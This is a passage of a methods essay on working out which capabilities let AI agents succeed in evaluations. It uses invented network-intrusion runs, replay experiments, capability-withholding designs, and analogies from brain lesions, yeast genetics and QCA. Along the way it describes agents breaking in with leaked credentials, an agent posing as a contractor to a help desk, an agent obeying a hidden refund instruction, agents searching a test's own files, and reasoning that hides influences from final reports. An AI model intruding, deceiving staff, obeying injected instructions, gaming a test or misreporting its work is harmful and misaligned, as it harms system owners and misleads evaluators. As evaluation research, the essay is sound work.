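Several tools support this work. Dubois and colleagues use Inspect Scout, an open-source library, and Kirgis and colleagues use Docent, from the research organisation Transluce. *Transect* (2026) describes a newer package for long runs. The package reads logs from Inspect, an AI evaluation framework, and applies fixed rules and optional language-model judges to the activity of agents and their sub-agents. Users define the behaviours to look for in a reusable file. Evaluators have reason to keep the full logs, because the package can recover only activity recorded in the source log and its reports need the original transcripts to show excerpts.

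Published error rates vary greatly with the task. Precision is the share of a scanner's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the scanner finds. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

| What the automated reader looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent refused (Dubois and colleagues) | F1 of 0.998 |
| Faulty airline tasks, GPT-5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Precision 0.66, recall 0.92 |
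| Faulty airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Precision 0.73, recall 0.96 |

The refusal result is impressive, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project labelled the validation set. On the airline tasks, both models found nearly every fault but also flagged many sound tasks. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed with an earlier team of reviewers about 9 of the 50 tasks, so the human labels were uncertain too. They also made their final labels after obtaining the models' answers, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

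Finding the step that decided a run is harder still. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models asked to name the decisive step of a failed run in Who&When, a test of this skill. A high score on such a test can also mislead, because earlier work cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. A scanner can help the team find passages about passwords, but scoring well at spotting refusals doesn't make its account of how an agent got in reliable.

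### A procedure for one run

Process tracing and log analysis can be combined into a procedure for a single deviant success.

1. **Write down the rival explanations before reading.** For the invented runs, these are an exploit that the coders missed, a lucky guess, credentials and persuasion. Collier's 2019 addendum notes that rivals aren't always mutually exclusive. An employee might reveal a password, for example, so the team has to decide in advance whether that counts as credentials or persuasion.
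2. **List what each explanation predicts**, including where in the log the evidence should be. Persuasion predicts a message to an employee before the agent enters. If an unexpected explanation turns up later, the team should add it to the list and weigh all the evidence again.
3. **Mark the step at which A would normally be used.** The typical successes show where this is. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a language model where a run departed from the standard solution, though given the 14% figure a person should check the answer.
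4. **Find what stood in its place.** In the intrusion, this is whatever gave the agent its first access.
5. **Check that later steps depended on it.** An agent may log in with a password, then open a second way in and reach the data through that. The password would then be idle.
6. **Have a second reader code the run blind**, without knowing the team's claim, the first reader's answer or the scanner's output.
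7. **Compare the run with a typical success on the same task and with a failed run that also lacked A.** If the failed run contains everything that supposedly explains the success, something is missing from the explanation.

### One invented transcript

In the first deviant run, the agent scans the network from outside and finds a web server with outdated software. In the typical successes, agents start writing an exploit at this point. This agent instead opens a backup script on a public file share and finds the password of a maintenance account. It logs in with that account, uses it to move from machine to machine, and copies the data.

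The team now estimates how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the agent got in with credentials than if each rival explanation were true. Both the run and these estimates are invented.

| Evidence | Against a missed exploit | Against a lucky guess | Against persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened a file with a valid password before entering | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The network recorded a first-time login with that password, just before the agent's first command inside | 30 | 100 | 3 |
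| The agent sent no message to an employee before entering | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The agent's closing report says that it used the password | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All four multiplied | 270 | 900 | 2,700 |
| In decibels | 24 | 30 | 34 |

For the first row, the team found that the agent had opened such a file before entering in 7 of its 36 typical successes. It therefore estimated the chance of this at about 0.2 under the rival explanations and 0.9 if the agent got in with credentials. The second row is the strongest evidence against a missed exploit, but it isn't conclusive because an exploit might have revealed the same password. It is weak evidence against persuasion because an employee could also have supplied the password, so the case against persuasion depends mainly on the missing message. The closing report gets a ratio of only 2 because agents' reports can be wrong.

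A sceptic who first thought a missed exploit ten times as likely as credentials should now favour credentials by 27 to 1. This is strong support, but the total against a missed exploit is below Fairfield and Charman's standard of 30 decibels.

The later steps depended on the login, because every command inside the network ran under the maintenance account. A second reader, who knew nothing about the claim, also identified the password as the way in. In a typical success on the same network, the agent opened the same script, ignored the password and wrote an exploit. In a failed run without an exploit, the agent opened the script but never tried the password, so having the password available was not enough to get in. The agents in the deviant run and the failed one may also have differed in other ways, which a comparison of two runs can't rule out.

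### Why a transcript can mislead

An agent's reasoning text often explains why the agent did something, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether reasoning models acknowledge the influence of hints about the answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. An evaluator who has only the final report could therefore miss an influence that the agent's reasoning acknowledges.

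The measurement was also uncertain, since one automated classifier classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%. Their results differed most for hints that put social pressure on the model to agree. An evaluator should look for actions that confirm a statement such as "I'll try the account first" before relying on it.

Logs can also omit steps. A scaffold, the software that runs the model and its tools, may record a command but not its output, or leave out what a sub-agent did. A missing message to an employee is good evidence against persuasion only if the log would have recorded such a message. The team can check this by sending a test message and seeing whether the log records it.

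The hardest problem is that a reader can fit a plausible story to almost any run, because a long transcript contains many files, failed commands and remarks, and some will suit whichever explanation the reader prefers. Written predictions and blind coding reduce this risk, but they don't show what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

### Replaying the run from an intermediate step

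An evaluator can test directly how a run reached its end by replaying it, which means restoring the environment to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several current methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event in this way and measure the difference in the outcome. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a narrow version for search agents, removing one document from a list of ten results and keeping everything before that point identical.

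Its account attributes every later difference in the agent's behavior to the missing document. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single replay, because an agent can behave differently even when nothing has changed. Shah notes that the outputs of commercially hosted models vary between identical requests even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. A fair comparison therefore needs several replays with the document and several without it.

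Canale and Soulis build such a control into their test. When another model proposes a better action for one step of a failed run, they restore the exact state before that step and calculate

effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

from five continuations of each kind. The second term works like a placebo, since it removes successes that the agent would have achieved anyway. The tasks take place in a simulated back office, and the software confirms that it reproduces every earlier observation exactly before it changes anything.

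On 62 failures, the best of 13 models achieved an effect of 51.3 percentage points, although no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Five failures were not repaired by any model. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points, so the shortcut of blaming the last step doesn't carry over to this test. Canale and Soulis add that an effective repair need not fix the earliest cause. The same caution applies to successes, because disconnecting the database would stop any intrusion without showing how the agent got in.

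Shah's method finds the point at which a run became committed to its outcome. In his example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision to obey matters more than the command that issued the refund. To locate that decision, the method keeps everything before a chosen step and repeatedly has the agent redo the step and continue from there.

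Redoing an early, irrelevant step also redoes every later one, including the decision that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount. When two steps matter only in combination, he uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over the different sets of steps that could be held fixed. In a simulation where a bad outcome required two steps to go wrong, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

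Researchers can replay reasoning in a similar way. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples a model's reasoning from a given sentence onward, keeps the cases where the replacement sentence differs in meaning, and measures how much the distribution of final answers changes. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered more than those that recall facts or calculate. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a deleted idea may reappear. If the team removed the sentence "I'll try the account first" and the agent had the same idea two steps later, the sentence would look unimportant even though the idea mattered. The team would have to keep removing the idea until it stopped reappearing.

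For the first deviant run, the team restores the network to the moment before the agent opened the backup script. It then makes 20 replays with the script unchanged and 20 with the password deleted from it. The agent reaches the data in 13 of the replays with the password and 2 of those without it. If the password made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur only about four times in 10,000. A missed exploit unrelated to the script can't easily explain the difference.

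In both successes without the password, the agent wrote an exploit. It could therefore write exploits at least occasionally, so the original run was the weaker kind of deviant success. To learn how an agent without that capability would perform, the team would have to withhold it throughout the task.

### The other two runs

In the second deviant run, the agent found an access key in a public code repository and used it to log in. The log shows no exploit and no contact with employees, and every later command used the same key. As before, replays succeed much less often without the key than with it.

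In the third run, the agent had no valid password until it wrote to the simulated help desk, posing as a new contractor, and an employee created an account for it. The team had decided in advance to count credentials as B only if the agent found them without anyone's help, so this login does not count. A coder who looked only for passwords would probably have assigned this run to credentials as well. When the team replaces the employee's reply with a refusal, the agent reaches the data in 1 of 20 replays, compared with 9 of 20 when the employee agrees.

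The team therefore traces two of the three deviant successes to credentials (B) and one to persuasion (C).

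## Telling a replaceable capability from one that never mattered

The imaginary team now knows how its three deviant agents got into the network, but not whether the exploits mattered in the 36 typical successes. The exploits may have given access that a password could also have given, which would make exploit writing replaceable, or they may have been incidental.

Taking exploit writing (A) away from agents shows whether it was replaceable or never mattered only if they also lack credentials (B), the possible substitute. Without credentials, losing A stops the agents if B could have replaced it, but changes nothing if A was incidental. When credentials are available, the agents succeed without A in both cases, either because they switch to credentials or because they never needed exploits.

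### Causes with a backup

Philosophers speak of redundant causation when an outcome had more than one potential cause, each of which would have been enough on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. This is preemption, because her shot stopped her partner from firing a shot that would also have killed him. If both bullets had struck at once, it would have been symmetrical overdetermination.

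An exploit can cause an agent's success even if the agent would have succeeded without it. Similarly, the woman who shot the dictator killed him, even though he would have died if she had stayed at home. In the typical success in which the agent ignored a valid password and wrote an exploit, the exploit got it in, although the password would probably have worked too.

On David Lewis's counterfactual theory, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Suppose a killer shoots a dictator, but her partner would have killed him if she hadn't taken aim. The death doesn't depend on her taking aim, but Lewis still counts her taking aim as a cause, because he defined a cause as the start of a chain of dependences. The bullet's flight depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because her partner has given up by the time it is in the air.

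This solution is harder to apply to agents, because their backups often remain available. If the team cut the connection that the exploit had opened, the agent could still succeed by going back for the password. To see what the exploit contributes, the team has to remove the password as well.

Lewis later extended his theory to chance events. In that version, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. This suits agents that succeed on only some attempts, so the team should compare success rates with and without the capability.

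### Withholding A, B, both and neither

The team randomly assigns 200 new runs of a single model to four versions of the network, 50 to each. It withholds A by patching the software flaws that earlier agents exploited, and B by deleting the exposed passwords and keys. In all four versions, the simulated help desk refuses every request, which rules out persuasion (C). Otherwise, agents without exploits or credentials could have persuaded the help desk to let them in, and A and B would have looked irrelevant.

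| Invented results | B available | B withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A available | 15 of 50 (30%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| A withheld | 12 of 50 (24%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

When agents can use credentials, the success rate is 6 percentage points lower without A than with it. With 50 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of withholding A runs from a gain of about 11 points to a loss of about 23, so the team can't tell whether withholding A alone lowers the success rate. When agents can't use credentials, withholding A lowers the rate from 28% to 0%. If A made no difference there, the chance that all 14 successes would occur in runs with A would be about 2 in 100,000.

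The results for credentials are similar. Without them, agents do 2 points worse if they can still use exploits and 24 points worse if they can't. Exploits and credentials can therefore replace each other on this network.

The next table shows why the team needed all four versions. It gives the success rates that each explanation predicts, ignoring chance variation.

| Explanation | Neither withheld | A withheld | B withheld | Both withheld |
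|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can replace each other | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| B does the work and A is incidental | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| A does the work and B is incidental | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Agents need both A and B | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither matters | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the team had withheld only A, three of the five explanations would have fitted a result near 30%. Withholding only B rules out the explanation that credentials alone account for success, and withholding both rules out the explanation that neither matters.

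A result of about 30% in all four versions would be ambiguous. Every agent needs a way into the network, so successes without A, B or C would mean there was one the team hadn't listed. The agents might have been using it all along, which would make their exploits incidental, or it might be a third substitute that they turned to only when the others were gone. The transcripts from the unrestricted network could settle this, since they show whether the later commands ran through the exploit or something else.

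The 0% is also less conclusive than it looks. If the true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. (A handy approximation for this bound is 3 divided by the number of runs.)

### When there are only observational data

An evaluator who can't run such an experiment has only records of what agents chose to do. In the original invented data, the success rate was 30.8% with an exploit and 3.6% without, but differences in general ability could produce that gap even if exploits didn't help.

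Suppose that half of the 200 runs came from a strong model and half from a weak one, and that writing an exploit made no difference to either.

| Model | Runs with an exploit | Runs without | Success rate in both | Expected successes with an exploit | Expected successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 94 | 6 | 38% | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Weak | 23 | 77 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 117 | 83 | | about 36 | about 3 |

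These totals match the real counts of 36 and 3, although the exploits in this scenario do nothing. General ability is a confounder here, meaning it affects both whether an agent writes an exploit and whether the agent succeeds.

Comparing runs by the same model removes part of the problem, but the strong model has only six runs without an exploit to compare with its other 94. A model may also write exploits mainly in runs that are already going well. Randomly assigning agents to versions of the network avoids both difficulties, because neither an agent's ability nor the progress of its run can affect the assignment.

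### Brain damage and spare systems

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in trying to find out which parts of the brain a task requires. If a patient with damage (a lesion) in one region could no longer read, that region seemed necessary for reading. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers long considered lesion studies the gold standard for showing necessity, and hoped to combine them with brain scans to find the regions both necessary and sufficient for a task.

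That hope faded because of degeneracy, the biologists' term for different structures that can do the same job. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup with either hand. In *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, Price and Friston (2002) pointed out that both methods can miss degeneracy. If two systems are active and either would be sufficient, a scan of a healthy person doesn't show that one would have been enough. If a patient has damage to only one of them, the patient may perform normally. They proposed alternating between the two methods, with scans of both healthy and brain-damaged people.

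In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), they called their own earlier search for necessary and sufficient regions misguided. If a task needs two areas working together, damage to either causes a deficit, but if either area can do the task alone, a deficit appears only when both are damaged. They therefore argued for comparing patients with different combinations of lesions, which is essentially the design the imaginary team used.

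In Price and Friston's example, one patient had damage to the parietal cortex, near the top of the brain, and to the deeper putamen and insula, and had trouble reading. Two other patients each had damage to only one of these regions and read normally. Price and Friston concluded that reading can use either a pathway through the parietal cortex or one through the putamen and insula. But the result was unpublished, and the patient who had trouble also had the most extensive damage, which might have impaired reading for some other reason. A study of healthy people gives their conclusion some support, since those with more activity in the putamen while reading aloud tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

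Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, draw a distinction that also matters for AI agents. One person may have two systems for a task, with the spare either active or dormant. Or each person may have only one system, which differs from person to person.

Suppose the team had tested two models equally often, one that could enter only with exploits and one that could enter only with credentials, each with a 30% success rate. The combined success rate would have been 30% with nothing withheld, 15% without exploits, 15% without credentials and 0% without either. Withholding exploits would have stopped one model completely and left the other unaffected, but the combined rate would have made it look as if agents could partly make up for the loss. The team avoided this problem by testing a single model, but it doesn't know whether other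 models can also switch methods.

### Double knockouts in yeast

Geneticists can remove genes deliberately, so they have tested far more combinations. A yeast cell has about 6,000 genes. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017) report in *TheCellMap.org* that only about 20% are individually required for survival under standard laboratory conditions. The other 80% might include both genes with a backup and genes that do nothing useful under those conditions.

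To find backups, geneticists look for synthetic lethality, where a cell survives either of two mutations with little harm but dies if it has both. Usaj and colleagues describe a collection of about 23 million double mutants. About 550,000 of these pairs, or around 2.4%, had a "negative interaction", meaning that the double mutant did worse than expected from the single ones. Many of these interactions were milder than synthetic lethality. *A semi-supervised learning approach to predict synthetic genetic interactions* describes an earlier screen in which Tong and colleagues tested about 650,000 pairs and found about 4,000 that killed or weakened the cell, which is less than 1%. So if a cell survives the loss of a gene, any particular other gene is unlikely to have been its backup.

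Geneticists usually predict the result for a double mutant by multiplying the results for the single mutants. In the invented data, agents without A kept 80% of their normal success rate (24/30) and agents without B kept 93% (28/30). If the effects of the two losses were independent, agents with neither capability should have succeeded in about 22% of runs (0.80 × 0.93 × 30%), or 11 of 50, but they failed in all 50. The expected rate is uncertain, but even if it were 10%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the probability of 50 straight failures would be only 0.5%.

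Yeast also had about 350,000 "positive interactions", where the double mutant did better than expected. This can happen when two genes contribute to the same nonessential group of proteins, because once one gene is gone, losing the other does no further harm. Similarly, if the only route to the data required both A and D, an agent that had already lost A would be no worse off without D.

But a negative interaction doesn't prove two separate routes. *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks* notes that the two genes may act in parallel pathways or in the same essential process. Likewise, an agent might succeed after losing either of two time-saving tools but run out of steps after losing both. To rule this out, the imaginary team reads the successful transcripts. All 12 successes without A used credentials and all 14 without B used exploits,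 as expected if there are two routes.

Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, tried to separate genes with backups from genes that the cell wasn't using. They gave yeast glucose containing a heavier form of carbon, then estimated which reactions were running from where that carbon ended up and a model of the cell's chemistry. Only 339 of 745 reactions were active. The genes for the inactive reactions were dispensable because a cell living on glucose had no use for them. Blank and colleagues considered this the main reason so many metabolic genes seem dispensable.

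They then examined 367 mutants, each missing one gene for an active reaction. Of these, 140 died and 227 survived. When they could identify why a mutant survived, the reason was a duplicate gene in about 75% of cases and an alternative chemical pathway in about 25%. The evidence for many of the duplicates was indirect. According to the model, the cell needed the reaction, but it survived without one of the genes for it, so another gene had presumably taken over. This inference depends on the model being right about which reactions are essential.

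Most of the idle genes perform functions that the cell needs in other conditions. Bradley, Gibney and colleagues (2019), in *Minor Isozymes Tailor Yeast Metabolism to Carbon Availability*, extended this idea to pairs of enzymes that catalyse the same reaction in the same part of the cell, where losing one had no known effect. They looked for conditions in which the cell produced the two in different patterns, to find out what each was for. Similarly, exploits that an evaluator finds to be incidental on one network may matter on another, such as one with better-protected passwords.

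### Removing critical tools from agents' tasks

In AI, the closest large study concerns ordinary tasks rather than harmful ones. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would recognise impossible tasks and stop. To create such tasks, the team took tasks from four existing tests in which agents have a fixed set of tools, and recorded which tools GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 used when they succeeded. If every successful run of a task used a certain tool, they treated that tool as critical and removed it. This turned 1,036 of the 2,327 original tasks into supposedly impossible ones.

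The method counts a tool as necessary because it appears in every success, just as the imaginary team did with exploits. Cheng and colleagues checked this inference on a random sample of 283 tasks. Two people experienced in building such agents judged whether any of the remaining tools could complete each task, and discussed the 12 tasks on which they disagreed. They confirmed that 268 tasks (94.7%, 95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.8%) were impossible.

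The other 15 tasks were still possible in their judgement, for different reasons:

| Why the task was still possible | Tasks | What it suggests about the removed tool |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent tool remained | 8 | Replaceable |
| The request already contained the information that the tool would have looked up | 2 | Probably incidental |
| The annotators gave no clear reason | 5 | Unknown |

In one of the eight tasks with an equivalent tool, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. The remaining tools in these eight tasks are plausible substitutes, but nobody reran an agent to see whether it would find them. In one of the two tasks where the request already contained the information, the missing tool looked up a customer's ID from an email address, but the customer had already given the ID. All three models had still used the tool in their successful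 runs, so an agent can apparently use a tool every time it succeeds without needing it.

The 94.7% figure doesn't show that almost every capability found in all successes is necessary. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only closed sets of tools, because an agent that can find new tools may get around the loss. Someone who breaks into a real network isn't limited to a closed set. In 96 of the 283 tasks, they also removed several tools at once, and the annotators judged only the whole set. Such a task could be impossible because just one of those tools was missing. The imaginary team would have the same problem if it had tested only the network with everything available and the one with neither A nor B.

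The paper also reports that agents completed hundreds of the impossible tasks. This is weak evidence that they found substitutes, because the counts probably include failures. They match the number of times each model carried on when it should have stopped. For instance, GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.8% of the 445 tasks from one test, which is 106 tasks, and the paper lists 106 as completed. The agents also had instructions not to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge or try workarounds with unrelated tools, so the experiment was a poor way to find out which substitutes would work.

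### How withholding goes wrong

The team's experiment works only if A and B were really removed. If the team had overlooked one unpatched flaw, some agents would have written exploits even in the networks without A, and the team might have concluded that exploits didn't matter. It therefore needs to check every success in a restricted network for the capability that was supposed to be missing. A model may also know enough to succeed without a tool that has been removed. Cheng and colleagues read 100 runs they had classed as successes on impossible tasks, and in 91 of them the model had given its final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised some of the answers.

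Removing one thing can also damage another. In yeast, deleting a gene sometimes disrupts its neighbour on the chromosome, and Usaj and colleagues found that this might have affected the results for 392 genes, fewer than 7% of those tested. Damage to one part of the brain can also change activity in a distant part, sometimes only during certain tasks. *Modules and brain mapping* describes a patient with a lesion in the putamen. Part of the patient's frontal lobe was less active than normal during reading, but not during object naming.

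For the imaginary team, the main danger is that deleting the passwords and patching the servers also broke something the agents needed to move through the network (D). All 50 runs without A and B would then have failed even if there was another way in. The team can test this by giving agents a working account on the restricted network and measuring how often they reach the data. If they reach it about as often as agents that got into the unrestricted network by themselves, D is probably intact.

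Patching the flaws also isn't quite the same as removing an agent's skill. An agent that can write exploits may waste much of its budget on patched servers, while one that can't might look for passwords sooner. The 24% could therefore underestimate how well an agent without the skill would do. The team could instead test a model that fails a good component test for exploit writing, but that model might also be worse at everything else, so a lower success rate could again reflect weaker general ability.

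Finally, a system may find routes after losing a part that it never used before. When Blank and colleagues removed a gene called *zwf1*, the cell made up for part of the loss by running another section of its chemistry in reverse. Similarly, according to *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, patients who can no longer recognise whole words may instead read regularly spelled words aloud by working out the sounds from the letters. If the original system is only partly damaged, recovery may involve relearning with what remains of it. A test soon after the damage could miss an ability that returns later.

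Agents may also try another route when a familiar one is blocked. For example, Kouremetis and colleagues found that the threat of failure reduced forbidden web searches but not searches of the test's own files. If agents find a new route only after losing both exploits and credentials, their success doesn't mean that those capabilities never mattered, because the new route is another substitute for them.

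Failing to find a new route in 50 short runs also doesn't show that none exists. One of the first 38 yeast mutants that Blank and colleagues built, a strain lacking the gene *gnd1*, couldn't grow on glucose alone. But when they searched for survivors, they found cells that had further mutations and could grow on glucose alone. The team running the agents could search similarly by giving those on the network without A and B a much larger budget and notes from the failed runs.

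## Rewriting the requirement as one of several capabilities

The imaginary team's three deviant successes relied on credentials (B) or persuasion (C), so the claim that every success requires an exploit (A) is false. The weaker claim that every success requires at least one of A, B or C may still be true. But the team could rescue almost any claim with a disjunctive requirement like this, by adding whatever the latest exception used, so it needs rules for when an addition is justified.

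### Three sources of deviance

In *Combining QCA and Process Tracing in Set-Theoretic Multi-Method Research*, Schneider and Rohlfing (2013) describe how to revise a claim of necessity after finding exceptions. They use QCA to find a pattern across many cases, then trace the process in a few of them. When a case has the outcome without the supposedly necessary condition, they consider three possible explanations.

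One possibility is that the case, which for the imaginary team would be a run, falls outside the population the claim covers. The researcher should then exclude it.

Another is calibration, which means deciding where to draw the line between having a condition and lacking it. Suppose the team counts code as an exploit only if the agent wrote it from scratch. If an agent succeeds by adapting a published exploit, its success is deviant, but a slightly broader definition would make it typical. Schneider and Rohlfing allow researchers to move the line if both theory and evidence support the change.

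The remaining source of the contradiction is the claim itself, which may include too many conditions or omit an alternative. If the team had claimed that every success requires both an exploit and stealth, a successful intrusion that used an exploit without stealth would contradict it, and the natural fix would be to remove stealth from the claim. If the claim omits an alternative, the fix is to add it with "or".

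### Three tests for an added alternative

Schneider and Rohlfing set three tests for a condition that a researcher wants to add:

- the deviant case has the condition
- the condition does the same job as every alternative already on the list
- the outcome would not have occurred without it

The last test has two wordings, one for the deviant case and one for the typical case it is compared with. The wording for the deviant case makes more sense, because a typical case already meets the requirement through another alternative.

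Credentials and persuasion pass the first two tests because together they cover the three deviant successes and, like exploits, get the agent into the network.

When the team deleted the password from the first deviant run, the agent still succeeded in 2 of 20 replays. Those successes are no reason to leave credentials off the list, because in both replays the agent met the requirement by writing an exploit instead. A proper counterfactual test has to remove all the alternatives together. The team did this in its experiment, and all 50 runs failed.

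The backup copy on an outside server (E) would not do the same job as A, B and C, because an agent that finds it never has to enter the network. If that route exists, "A or B or C or E" is still a true requirement, but its members share no obvious function. Thiem and Schneider, whose dispute is described below, disagree mainly about whether such a requirement is worth stating.

Schneider and Rohlfing also advise tracing at least one case for each alternative, preferably one that has only that alternative, since a case with two makes it hard to tell what each contributed. Findings from a case apply only to other cases with the same alternative. For example, tracing an intrusion by password may show that the agent has to find a valid account first, but this is little evidence about intrusions by exploit. They also recommend comparing the deviant case with one typical case for each alternative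 on the list, because the new condition has to serve the same function as all of them.

### Trade policy in Latin America

Schneider and Rohlfing demonstrate the procedure on data from an earlier study of 61 administrations in 11 Central and Latin American countries. The outcome is incremental trade liberalization, which 37 of the administrations carried out.

No single condition was present often enough to meet the usual standard for necessity, a consistency of at least 0.90. Positive economic growth came closest. Schneider and Rohlfing then changed the requirement to either growth or normal inflation, arguing that both are signs of a "conducive economic environment". The three remaining exceptions were two administrations in Bolivia in the 1980s and one in Venezuela from 1994 to 1999.

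Next they suppose that process tracing in one of the exceptions points to an unstable exchange rate. To justify adding it, a researcher would need evidence that politicians in Venezuela saw an unstable currency as favourable to liberalization. All three exceptions had unstable exchange rates, so the addition makes the requirement fit every case of liberalization.

| Requirement | Liberalizing administrations that met it | Consistency | Coverage |
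|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 32 of 37 | 0.86 | Not given |
| Growth or normal inflation | 34 of 37 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Growth, normal inflation or an unstable exchange rate | 37 of 37 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Coverage, the share of cases meeting the requirement that also have the outcome, fell only slightly. Schneider and Rohlfing describe the final requirement as fully consistent and non-trivial.

The numbers don't support calling the requirement "non-trivial". If 37 liberalizing administrations make up 0.61 of those that met the requirement, about 61 administrations met it, and there were only 61 in total. (If only 60 had met it, coverage would have rounded to 0.62.) The 24 administrations that did not liberalize therefore also had a "conducive economic environment", so the requirement does not exclude any administration.

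The addition also removes a useful comparison. Before the addition, Schneider and Rohlfing could compare Peru from 1980 to 1985, which had growth and liberalized, with Peru from 1990 to 1995, which had neither growth nor liberalization but matched the earlier period on the other recorded conditions. But the exchange rate was unstable in both periods, so both meet the longer requirement. No remaining case fails to meet it, so nobody can check what happens when it isn't met.

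Schneider and Rohlfing used the example only to illustrate method and made no claim about trade policy. It still shows how easily a requirement can become uninformative while its scores look respectable.

### How to make any requirement true

Adding an alternative never lowers consistency, because every success that met the old requirement also meets the new one. With enough alternatives, consistency reaches 1 even if the alternatives are unrelated to success.

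Suppose all three of the team's deviant successes happened on a Tuesday. Then every success involved an exploit or happened on a Tuesday, so "A or Tuesday" has a consistency of 1. The day of the week is obviously irrelevant, but the team could wrongly accept a more plausible feature, such as a long planning phase or a particular scripting language.

Such coincidences are also common with only a few exceptions. If coders record 20 irrelevant features, each present in a random half of the runs, the chance that a given feature appears in all three exceptions is 1 in 8. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. A team that searches its transcripts for something the exceptions share will therefore almost certainly find it. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the resulting claim fits chance patterns in one data set and is likely to fail on the next.

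### Coverage and relevance

Researchers use coverage and relevance to detect requirements that are true only because nearly everything meets them. Let N be the number of runs, m the number of runs that meet the requirement, and s the number of successes that meet it. Then

coverage = s / m

relevance of necessity = (N − m) / (N − s)

Relevance is the number of runs that don't meet the requirement, divided by the number of all runs except successes that meet it. It is 0 if every run meets the requirement, and 1 if only successes meet it.

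Of the team's 200 runs, 117 meet requirement A, including 36 successes, so the requirement's relevance is (200 − 117) / (200 − 36), or 83/164. For the Tuesday requirement, suppose 13 of the failures without an exploit also happened on a Tuesday.

| Requirement | Successes that meet it | Failures that meet it | Consistency | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 81 | 0.923 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
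| A or B | 38 | 93 | 0.974 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| A, B or C | 39 | 101 | 1.000 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| A or Tuesday | 39 | 94 | 1.000 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Each real alternative added to the requirement raises consistency and lowers relevance. When consistency is 1, N − s is the number of failures and every run that lacks the requirement is a failure, so relevance is the share of failures in which the requirement was missing. That share is 60 of 161 for "A, B or C" and 0 of 24 for the final trade-policy requirement. Before Schneider and Rohlfing added the exchange rate, the trade-policy requirement's relevance was 9/27, or 0.33.

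Coverage gave no such warning in the trade example because it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If every case meets a requirement, its coverage equals the share of cases with the outcome, which is 37/61, or about 0.61, in the trade data and 39/200, or about 0.20, in the invented intrusion data. So 0.61 is the lowest coverage a fully consistent requirement could have had in the trade data, but it would be very high for the intrusions.

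Relevance has a weakness too, since it depends on which failures are in the data. If the team added 200 failed runs by an agent too weak to find any way in, the relevance of "A, B or C" would rise from 0.37 to 0.72 (260/361), even though the intrusion would still require the same capabilities.

In the table, "A or Tuesday" also scores higher than "A, B or C" on both coverage and relevance. The team can use these scores to spot a requirement that is too broad, but not to tell a real alternative from a coincidence. It needs evidence about how the alternative works, or new runs, to do that.

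### Thiem's case for a purely formal necessity

Researchers who use QCA disagree about whether a list of alternatives needs anything more than a good fit. Thiem (2017) argues in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* that common practice is biased against requirements with several alternatives. He made the same argument in a 2015 working paper with the same title.

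Thiem treats necessity as a relation of formal logic, whose definition doesn't restrict the form of a necessary condition P. P can be a single condition or a long disjunction of conditions that need not share a concept. If P is necessary, so is "P or anything else". P also doesn't have to be a cause. Wet streets are necessary for rain, in the sense that it never rains without making them wet, but drying the streets wouldn't stop the rain. Similarly, if every intrusion leaves entries in the network's log, log entries are necessary for intrusion, but an agent needs no skill at producing them.

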